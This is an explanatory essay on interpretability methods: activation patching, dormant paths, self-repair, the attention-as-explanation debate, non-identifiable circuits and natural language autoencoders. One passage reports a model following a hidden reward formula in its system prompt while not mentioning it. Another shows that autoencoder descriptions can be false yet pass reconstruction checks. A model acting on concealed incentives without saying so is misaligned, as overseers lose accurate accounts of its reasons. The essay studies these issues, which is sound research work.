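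If the parity network compares digits, the state that records 36 as even should be interchangeable with the same state from any input whose first number is even, such as 80. States that the hypothesis doesn't mention could come from any input. If the network adds the numbers instead, swapping states this way gives it a random total and makes about half of its outputs wrong. Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether brackets balance.

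A vague hypothesis can pass too easily. For example, the hypothesis that every state matters in full detail, with nothing more specific, permits no replacements, so the model's behaviour cannot change. The result is also usually a single number, the percentage of the model's performance that survives. *interpretability science* objects that this number is hard to interpret without a comparison, and that effects can cancel. If scrambling improves the model's predictions on half the inputs and worsens them equally on the other half, the average stays the same and a wrong hypothesis looks right.

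The method of replacing activations also affects the results. The post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways such experiments vary and applies them to three published circuits. In more precise tests, two of the circuits were much less faithful than reported.

### A patch that opens its own path

One of those two circuits handles sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping together and the text continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small, an early language model, adds "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used the same task to show how a successful patch can mislead researchers about which part of a model produces a behavior. They begin with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always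 equals *x*. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so only the third unit determines the output.

Next, we patch along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, from a source input of 5 into an original input of 1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the original input and (5, 0, 5) for the source. The patch adds half of the first unit's difference to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied the input itself. But the third unit still holds 1, and the patch worked through the second unit, which is always zero when the network runs normally.

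To look for this in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues drew on an earlier analysis of the circuit by Wang and colleagues. Certain attention heads send a signal about which of the two names to avoid, by position, and later heads then copy the other name. Between them lies a layer of ordinary neurons that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute nothing significant. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that layer, and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite order, which should make the model answer "John":

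| What they copied | Share of the preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

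The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the component's output weights cancel, so changing it alone has no effect. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neuron layer are disconnected. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but copying just one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect depended on the disconnected part. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without the disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a success for the method.

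They think the same mechanism explains why, as Hase and colleagues found, a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact in a language model whether or not the fact seems to be stored in that layer. Such an edit can work by activating a dormant path.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these cases as facts about how representations are spread across neurons and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, even the third unit has a disconnected part, because raising it by 2 while lowering the second unit by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test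 rejected the unit that carries the input to the output.

This result depends on whether the direction is rescaled. Removing the disconnected part shortens it. Makelov and colleagues then rescale it to full length, whereas Wu and colleagues leave it short and believe that rescaling would make the problem worse. In this example, however, rescaling restores the output to 5. It does the same for the misleading direction, so both directions pass the rescaled test. The small network therefore shows that the test can fail to detect bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

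Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix two separate components, the neuron layer and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every such layer contains a pair of active signals that always cancel, which is another way one could describe the neuron layer.

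Wu and colleagues also argue that the patch in the neuron layer failed to find anything, because it flipped only 4.2% of answers on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. They warn that the other measure, the share of the model's preference that a patch removes, exaggerates small changes. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three effects of this size would together flip the answer.

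Wu and colleagues have the stronger argument about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only carries over the source's answer would pass this test, so new examples are needed to show that it does more.

The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make it the reference for every learned direction. Write **Δ** for the difference between the source state and the original state, and **w** for how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the state. For small changes, patching along a direction **d** of length 1 has the effect

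*e*(**d**) = (**d**·**w**)(**d**·**Δ**).

The effects of copying the state along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to **w**·**Δ**, the effect of copying the whole state. Copying part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than copying all of it only if copying the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose the state has two numbers, the inputs differ only in the first, and the output depends only on the second. The difference between the states is then **Δ** = (1, 0), and the output's weights are **w** = (0, 1). Copying the whole state from one input to the other doesn't change the output. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between **Δ** and **w** changes it by ½, and copying only the component along the perpendicular direction changes it by −½, so the two effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern, which can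 be called a dormant path or a cancelling pair.

When one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judged film reviews, intervening on a single learned direction in its last internal state moved the output three times as far as copying the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this kind of excess to how researchers train the directions. The usual objective rewards larger effects, so training favours directions that omit the parts of the state that counteract the effect. Across fourteen models, training directions to match the effect of the whole state removed most of the excess.

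The direction in GPT-2's neuron layer fails this standard because the whole layer does not have the intended effect. The direction in the residual stream passes, but its 17-point advantage over the whole stream is not additional evidence for it.

### Components that seem to step in

Interventions can also miss a component that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated by increasing its own effect. Suppose a layer adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and after its removal another layer adds 3 points more than before. The score falls by only 1, so the first layer looks unimportant. The paper raises the question of which layer is responsible for the answer, the one that contributes those 4 points in the intact network or the one that compensates for its removal.

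*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across model families and sizes. In Pythia-1B, many attention heads in the later layers showed it on ordinary text. The repair was imperfect, so removing a head often still affected the output. Researchers can detect the compensation by comparing what a head adds directly to the output in the intact model with the damage caused by removing it.

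*The Hydra Effect* called the behaviour surprising, because nobody removes layers when a model is in normal use, so a backup seems a waste of parameters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes an explanation that needs no backup. Some components act as counterweights to others even in the intact model. If one head adds 7 points and a counterweight that depends on it subtracts 3, removing the head removes both effects, and the score falls by 4 instead of 7. This looks like repair although nothing new has switched on. In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", all seven heads that fitted the paper's model of this relation were counterweights.

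Counterweights do not explain every case, because networks can also contain real duplicates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases where several pathways are each enough to produce the same output. If two paths both lead to "Austin", blocking either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who blocks them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Blocking both would show that they do. The paper therefore recommends a larger number of targeted interventions.

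Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the conditions under which an intervention supports a causal claim. For activation patching they list three: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the measured behaviour reflects the property in question. None of the ten papers they audited has a section on such assumptions, though six discuss them in part. Their second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, where one is unlikely to appear. Lin and Liu also ask researchers to test at least one assumption. For a learned direction, a first test of the second assumption is to copy the whole state as well, which takes one more model run per pair of inputs.

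## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Two explanations that contradict each other may both pass even a careful test. Language model researchers argued about this in 2019, when many of them treated attention weights as an explanation of which words mattered to an output. Jain and Wallace (2019) objected in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights often produce the same output.

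Jain and Wallace give the example of a scathing film review. A network that reads text word by word and then weights the words by attention gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, with a lot of attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights to emphasize other words, such as "was", and left the rest of the network unchanged. The output was still 0.01. A heat-map of the original weights suggests that the model reacted to "waste", while a heat-map of the new weights suggests that it reacted to "was". Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible.

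They repeated this on news articles, tweets and hospital notes, among other texts. For each input, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found weights that were almost entirely different from the originals. The main exception was notes on diabetic patients, probably because a few telling words determine the output there.

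Arithmetic partly explains the result, because different attention weights can produce the same average. Suppose the states of three words contribute 0, 1 and 2 to a score, and attention takes a weighted average of them. Putting all the attention on the second word gives 1, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. The film reviews in one dataset had a mean length of 179 tokens, so there are many ways to reach the same average.

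Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to Jain and Wallace's work. First, a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, and it might never have produced the ones that Jain and Wallace put in. Second, attention may provide one explanation without providing the only one, because "existence does not entail exclusivity". Wiegreffe and Pinter added that some of the tasks were poor test cases, because a network forced to attend equally to every word did almost as well on them.

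To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy an original network's outputs while attending to different words. This worked on all four datasets they tried, although the attention weights usually couldn't be changed as much as when Jain and Wallace changed them separately for each input. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave different sets of attention weights to a simpler classifier that considers each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with weights from an ordinary network, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. On notes about anaemia, it did equally well with the ordinary and the altered weights.

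Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. The experiment supports this, but a word can be useful to another classifier without having determined the original network's output. The retrained networks don't show that the original's attention was unfaithful either, since each heat-map could be faithful to its own network, just as one parity network might add and another compare. Jain and Wallace's overwriting is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness because it changed the attention within a single network, and if the output stays the same wherever the attention is placed, the heat-map cannot be the reason for that output.

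*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) partly solves this problem by removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the attention step's output. For example, if two words have identical internal states, it makes no difference how the model divides attention between them. After this removal, any two sets of weights that produce the same attention output become identical, so the explanation is unique again. But Jain and Wallace's alternative weights only had to give nearly the same final output from the model, and some of them may produce different attention outputs.

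### What identifiability requires

Statisticians call a model with unknown parameters θ identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data:

θ ≠ θ′ ⇒ *P*_θ ≠ *P*_θ′.

If a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels and reads 5 kg, the parcels might weigh 2 and 3 kg or 1 and 4 kg. Repeating the measurement won't show which is right, but weighing one parcel alone will.

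*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one of the allowed kind that meets the chosen standards, so identifiability depends on the standards as well as the network. For example, the parity network's mechanism is not identifiable from outputs alone, but it may be when interventions are also allowed.

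Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they answer the same question and simplify the network in the same way. So an explanation of one of the parity network's outputs cannot be incompatible with an explanation of why half of its outputs are "odd". Incompatible explanations either describe different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

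### All the explanations of a tiny network

To find out how common such conflicts are, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to let them check huge numbers of candidates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A parity network that compares its numbers computes XOR on their last digits.

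They searched in two ways, which correspond to the two main strategies for large models:

- **Find a circuit, then interpret it.** They tried every selection of neurons and connections and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted everything else. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The average circuit had about 536 consistent readings, or 45,543 in total.
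- **Choose an algorithm, then locate it.** They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could play the part of the intermediate steps, using interchange interventions as the test. Both algorithms reached 100% accuracy, with 159 different mappings between them.

Most of these explanations are incompatible, although every one has a perfect score.

One circuit from a similar network, for which Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings, shows how this happens. In some of the readings, one neuron is on when the inputs are *not both* 1, and another is on when *neither* is 1. If neither input is 1, they are also not both 1, so the second neuron is never on while the first is off. A neuron in the next layer is on when both of these are off. It might turn on whenever the first neuron is off, or only when both are off. These two readings differ only if the first neuron is off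 while the second is on, which never happens, so no input can distinguish them. The same neuron also has three levels of activity, and drawing the line between "off" and "on" in a different place gives a third reading.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

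Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect, up to about four gates, perhaps because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. Language models are much larger than these toy networks but also do far more, so we can't infer from the toy results how many explanations to expect for them. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network somewhat larger than the toy ones, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

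Later work has found alternatives in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that have different components but are functionally interchangeable. Finding different circuits with two prompts therefore does not necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' values with those from other inputs.

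### Matching any algorithm to any network

To locate an algorithm in a network, a researcher needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. Méloux and colleagues matched each step with a set of neurons. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, so it can match a step with directions that mix neurons. The definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible function as the map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with this freedom, and under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it.

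Sutter and colleagues assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network solves the task. Every layer must keep different inputs distinguishable and must have, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. They think these assumptions are reasonable in practice, but accept that the two about layers can fail.

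Such a map can make a parity network that compares its numbers pass a test for adding them. Suppose that both inputs can still be recovered from the activation at some layer, and that the map rewrites this activation as two items, the total and a complete record of the input. For 36 and 59, an experimenter replaces the total, 95, with 62 and leaves the record unchanged. No real input produces the total 62 together with a record of 36 and 59, so the map can turn this combination back into any activation, including one that makes the network output "even". If the map matches the output to the new total in this way for every possible swap, the network passes the test even though it still compares its numbers and the map does the adding.

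Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. These models cannot do the task, so in practice the match doesn't require a working network.

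Linear maps gave more sensible results. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the task, the accuracy of its linear map rose roughly in step with its performance. This suggests that linear maps are the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task. There is also evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

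The theorem guarantees that a cheating map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new inputs is therefore useful, but the test has to be demanding, because the same kind of map did very well on new sentences with familiar names. The experiments also don't show that every algorithm is easy to match. On a different task, an algorithm that starts by copying the first input stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to match it.

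### Four kinds of failure

Researchers often call explanations "fragile" when they change from one study to the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems behind this complaint:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices | A researcher uses a few different prompts and gets a different circuit |
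| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly | One number per word cannot predict the effect of every deletion in "Superb, never better" |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe finds bird species in an activation, and the researcher concludes that the network uses them |

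Estimation error is easy to confuse with non-identifiability, but more data reduces only estimation error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which a common method returned markedly different circuits after researchers paraphrased the prompts. The differences could be estimation error around one correct circuit. But if many circuits fit equally well, small changes to the prompts could also change which one the method finds.

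To make the difference precise, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate model, in a broader sense than LIME's formulas, so that circuits and probes count too. Researchers then have to specify three things: the questions *q* that the explanation should answer and how much each matters (μ), the set of allowed explanations (ℰ), and a measure of error (*D*). The overall error of an explanation *e* is

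*L*(*e*) = 𝔼[*D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)],

averaged over the questions according to μ. The task is identifiable if exactly one member of ℰ has the lowest error. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a special case. It equals 1 − *L* when the questions are interchange interventions of equal weight and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1.

Explanations can fail to be unique for two reasons, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that the observations fit several explanations, of which perhaps only one describes the mechanism. The paper associates it mainly with attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination means that the model has more than one way to produce the same output, as when two paths both lead to "Austin". It mainly affects circuits and other causal explanations. Two competing circuits may then both describe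 something real, so it is a mistake to call either one *the* mechanism.

### Validation without identification

Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification." A high validation score shows that an explanation agrees with the model on the test. Concluding that it also describes the cause requires assumptions that the test does not check.

Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. A smaller autoencoder lacked about a third of the directions that a larger one found, and some of the larger one's directions could be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's. Changing the model's behaviour by intervening along one of these directions shows that the direction has an effect, but not that the model's own concepts are the directions that particular autoencoder found.

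Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it. Three others did the same with some caveats. The remaining two, which kept validation and identification separate, were mainly about how such methods fail. None of the ten included a test that could have refuted its causal assumptions, although three examined how sensitive their results were. In the audit of 30 papers, between 19 and 26 used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how one resolves disagreements between the coders.

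These counts are rough. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A later recoding agreed even less with the original results, at 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because it shows how unclear the papers are, but it could equally show that the coding categories were unclear. Their main argument doesn't depend on the counts, because a causal claim needs its assumptions no matter how many papers leave them out.

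Lin and Liu propose a norm from econometrics, where researchers still argue about causes but usually state the assumptions behind their claims. In a paper on a model's mechanisms, researchers would list their assumptions, test at least one, state whether their claim is causal and how the evidence supports it, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. Lin and Liu recognise that this could become boilerplate. Disclosure can't make an explanation unique, but it helps readers see what they can challenge.

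### Fewer candidates or more questions

One response to competing explanations is to narrow the set of allowed ones, for example by preferring the simplest. Another is to test the explanations with more interventions on the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny example in which we can test both responses.

The network receives an input *X* of 0 or 1, copies it into two internal states, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either state is 1. The usual test of a circuit sets every state outside the circuit to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. Circuits containing only *A*, only *B*, or both all pass perfectly.

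Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the circuit that contains both states, but leaves *A* and *B* tied. No other simplicity criterion can break the tie, because the network treats the two states exactly alike.

If an experimenter sets *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only *B* is wrong, because it gives *A* no role and so predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 refutes the circuit with only *A* in the same way. The only circuit left is the one with both states, which the preference for simplicity had already ruled out.

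Choosing the simplest explanation is therefore risky while the tests are still weak. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity would be enough to decide between explanations of their networks, and ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Adding test questions is safer. If at least one allowed explanation answers every question correctly, more questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer them all correctly.

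It is hard to know which questions to add. In the example we can see both pathways, but in a large network, pathways may matter only in certain contexts, and nobody has a list of the interventions that would separate them. It is also doubtful whether some interventions are relevant. An experimenter could separate two readings of the XOR circuit by switching on the "neither" neuron while the "not both" neuron is off. But this would put the network in a state it never enters on its own, much like a patch that opens a dormant path.

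More interchange interventions can't solve Sutter and colleagues' problem either, because an unrestricted map can pass all of them. The researcher has to restrict the map instead. A restriction may exclude the true explanation, but reporting the remaining error gives some protection against this. If a network stores a total in a non-linear way, for example, linear maps may all score badly. The researcher can then conclude only that no linear account fits, not that the network has no total.

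### When several explanations remain

If several explanations still pass the tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them rather than an arbitrary one. For the network with two copies, the usual circuit test would justify saying that either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour. That is more useful than a diagram of one circuit, because anyone who wants to disable the behaviour then knows to block both pathways.

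Reporting every explanation is less practical for the XOR network, which has tens of thousands, and impossible for a large model, where nobody can list them all. A researcher could instead run the search many times and report what the results have in common. If different circuits do the same job, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, their shared function is better supported than any particular list of components. Repeated searches may still miss an important alternative.

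Expecting a single explanation may also be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. On this view, Wu and colleagues could defend distributed alignment search by pointing out that its results are useful for both. Méloux and colleagues also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions.

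Several explanations can be correct at different levels of detail. "The network compares last digits" is compatible with an account of how forty neurons carry out the comparison. But adding the numbers and comparing their last digits are competing explanations at the same level. Someone who only wants the parity of two numbers below 100 can ignore the conflict, but it matters for larger numbers, because explanations that fit all the tested cases can predict different results on new ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the pragmatic view, but points out that someone who believes in one true algorithm also needs identifiability, which means that the evidence singles out that algorithm.

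Some apparent conflicts are only differences in labelling. For example, the algorithms "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are 1" both fitted one of Méloux and colleagues' networks. They differ only in whether the intermediate states record a statement or its opposite, and no intervention could tell them apart. The definition in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows researchers to treat such pairs as one explanation. Relabelling doesn't explain the 45,543 readings of the XOR circuits, though, because Méloux and colleagues had already excluded readings that only swap 0 and 1.

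## Does rebuilding an internal state from a description show that the description is true?

If the map between a network and an algorithm is flexible enough, a wrong algorithm can pass every interchange test. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) raise a similar worry because they use two entire language models as maps, one from an activation to English and one from that English back to an activation.

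Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions to train a model on. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead counts a description as good if a second model can use it to rebuild the activation accurately, but a description could pass that test without being true.

### The round trip

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with two copies of the model they want to explain. One becomes the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, and the other becomes the reconstructor. A single activation makes the following trip:

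1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation **h** at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt with **h** in place of one word, and writes a description *z*.
3. The reconstructor reads *z* but not the original text. It has only the layers up to the one that produced **h**, and a learned linear step turns its last state into an estimate of **h**, written AR(*z*).

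Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

𝓛 = 𝔼[‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²].

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. Descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error get a higher reward, which makes the verbaliser more likely to write similar ones.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

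FVE = 1 − 𝓛 / 𝔼[‖**h** − **h̄**‖²],

where **h̄** is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of always guessing the average. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Both halves therefore start by learning from examples that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Claude read pieces of text that stopped at random points and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. It never saw the activations, so its examples are guesses about the model based on the text. Training on them brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training begins.

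Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that 𝓛 does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In early runs without Claude's examples, the verbaliser sometimes began to produce garbled text while the FVE went up. Training the verbaliser on the examples prevents this, together with a penalty that keeps its writing close to how it wrote after that training.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

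The model that writes the descriptions and the one that reconstructs activations from them could score well by using a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings. The descriptions also became more informative during training in five tests where the researchers knew some of what an activation should contain, although some of the gains were small.

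They then examined individual claims. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text referred to a chronicle called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. They used another model, Haiku 4.5, to split descriptions like this into separate claims and check each one against the text. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These are averages over noisy results, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

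The most striking evidence comes from editing descriptions. In the couplet example, the NLA's text mentioned "rabbit" before Opus 4.6 had written the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in that text. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two estimates to Opus's activation at the line break. Opus then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

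The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the behaviour is fragile and doesn't seem to occur when people use Opus through its public interface.

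Descriptions have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the message suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

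### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld accept most of this evidence but deny that reconstruction can certify an explanation. A description identifies a state if it picks that state out from others, and characterises it if it reports what the state does in the model. They argue that a description can be good enough to rebuild the state from if it only identifies it.

In one hypothetical example, an NLA describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part tells the reconstructor roughly where the activation lies. If the reconstructor needs nothing else, the score would stay the same if someone deleted the second part or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Yet a reader would learn the state's role only from the original description, and the replacement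 would mislead them. Changing the state and watching the output could distinguish the two accounts of its role, because they predict different effects.

In practice, a characterising phrase will usually shift the estimate a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the phrase is then scored on the direction of that shift, whether or not it is true. A false phrase improves the score if it happens to move the estimate closer to the activation.

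They read the deletion results in the same way. They argue that if the score measured truth, a false claim would lower it by the same amount whether or not the claim was related to the text. This does not follow, because a measure of approximate truth would also penalize the wrong Korean chronicle less than a claim about football. Their stronger point is that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what a state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not extend its results to such claims.

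The edited descriptions provide evidence about what states do, but that evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld also think the reward experiment doesn't settle what the state represents. Adding the difference might change what Opus believes about the reward, or it might act like a new line in the prompt that announces a penalty, and either would produce more odd numbers.

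In the rhyme experiment, besides adding the difference to Opus's activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus's rhyme. The same replacement did work on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. The researchers therefore suggest that the NLA on Opus may have read the wrong layer. Even so, the failed replacement makes the Opus result weaker than the changed rhyme alone suggests.

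The prediction test by Karvonen and colleagues also fits this distinction. The NLA texts usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never connected the two.

Some descriptions are hard to divide in this way. In "the model plans to end the line with *rabbit*", "rabbit" identifies the state and "plans" characterises it, but someone who knows that the state occurs before the model writes the line may reasonably infer a plan. Šekrst and Geld's argument is compatible with that inference, but shows that the FVE gives no further support for it.

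### Starting from false statements

If reconstruction doesn't make the words true, their meaning has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious source is Claude's examples. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect a change in what the words stand for. Suppose someone swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description, and makes the reconstructor swap them back before it uses the text. Writing σ for the swap, the new estimate is

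AR(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = AR(*z*).

Neither the estimates nor the FVE change, but a person who reads the new descriptions as ordinary English will think Opus planned to rhyme with "mouse". The proof covers any relabelling the reconstructor can undo, however misleading to a human reader.

An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows something similar happening in a trained NLA. The experimenters used Anthropic's published code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from the usual kind of examples. For the other, they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. Claude wrote, for instance, that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the two NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit where a claim was partly right:

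| | Usual examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after learning from the examples | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after learning from the examples | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, 99.3% of the second NLA's claims about the text were false, but its FVE was only 0.02 lower. The first NLA's claims also became less accurate as its FVE improved.

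The experimenters suggest two explanations. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and the reconstruction depends heavily on that word. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each example, which covers the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may themselves carry information. If texts about weaving regularly lead to claims about Portuguese villages, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese villages" as a sign of weaving.

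Training did remove some falsehoods. In another run, the experimenters added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every example, and the verbaliser dropped it within the first 100 of roughly 780 reinforcement learning steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training does not discourage it in the same way.

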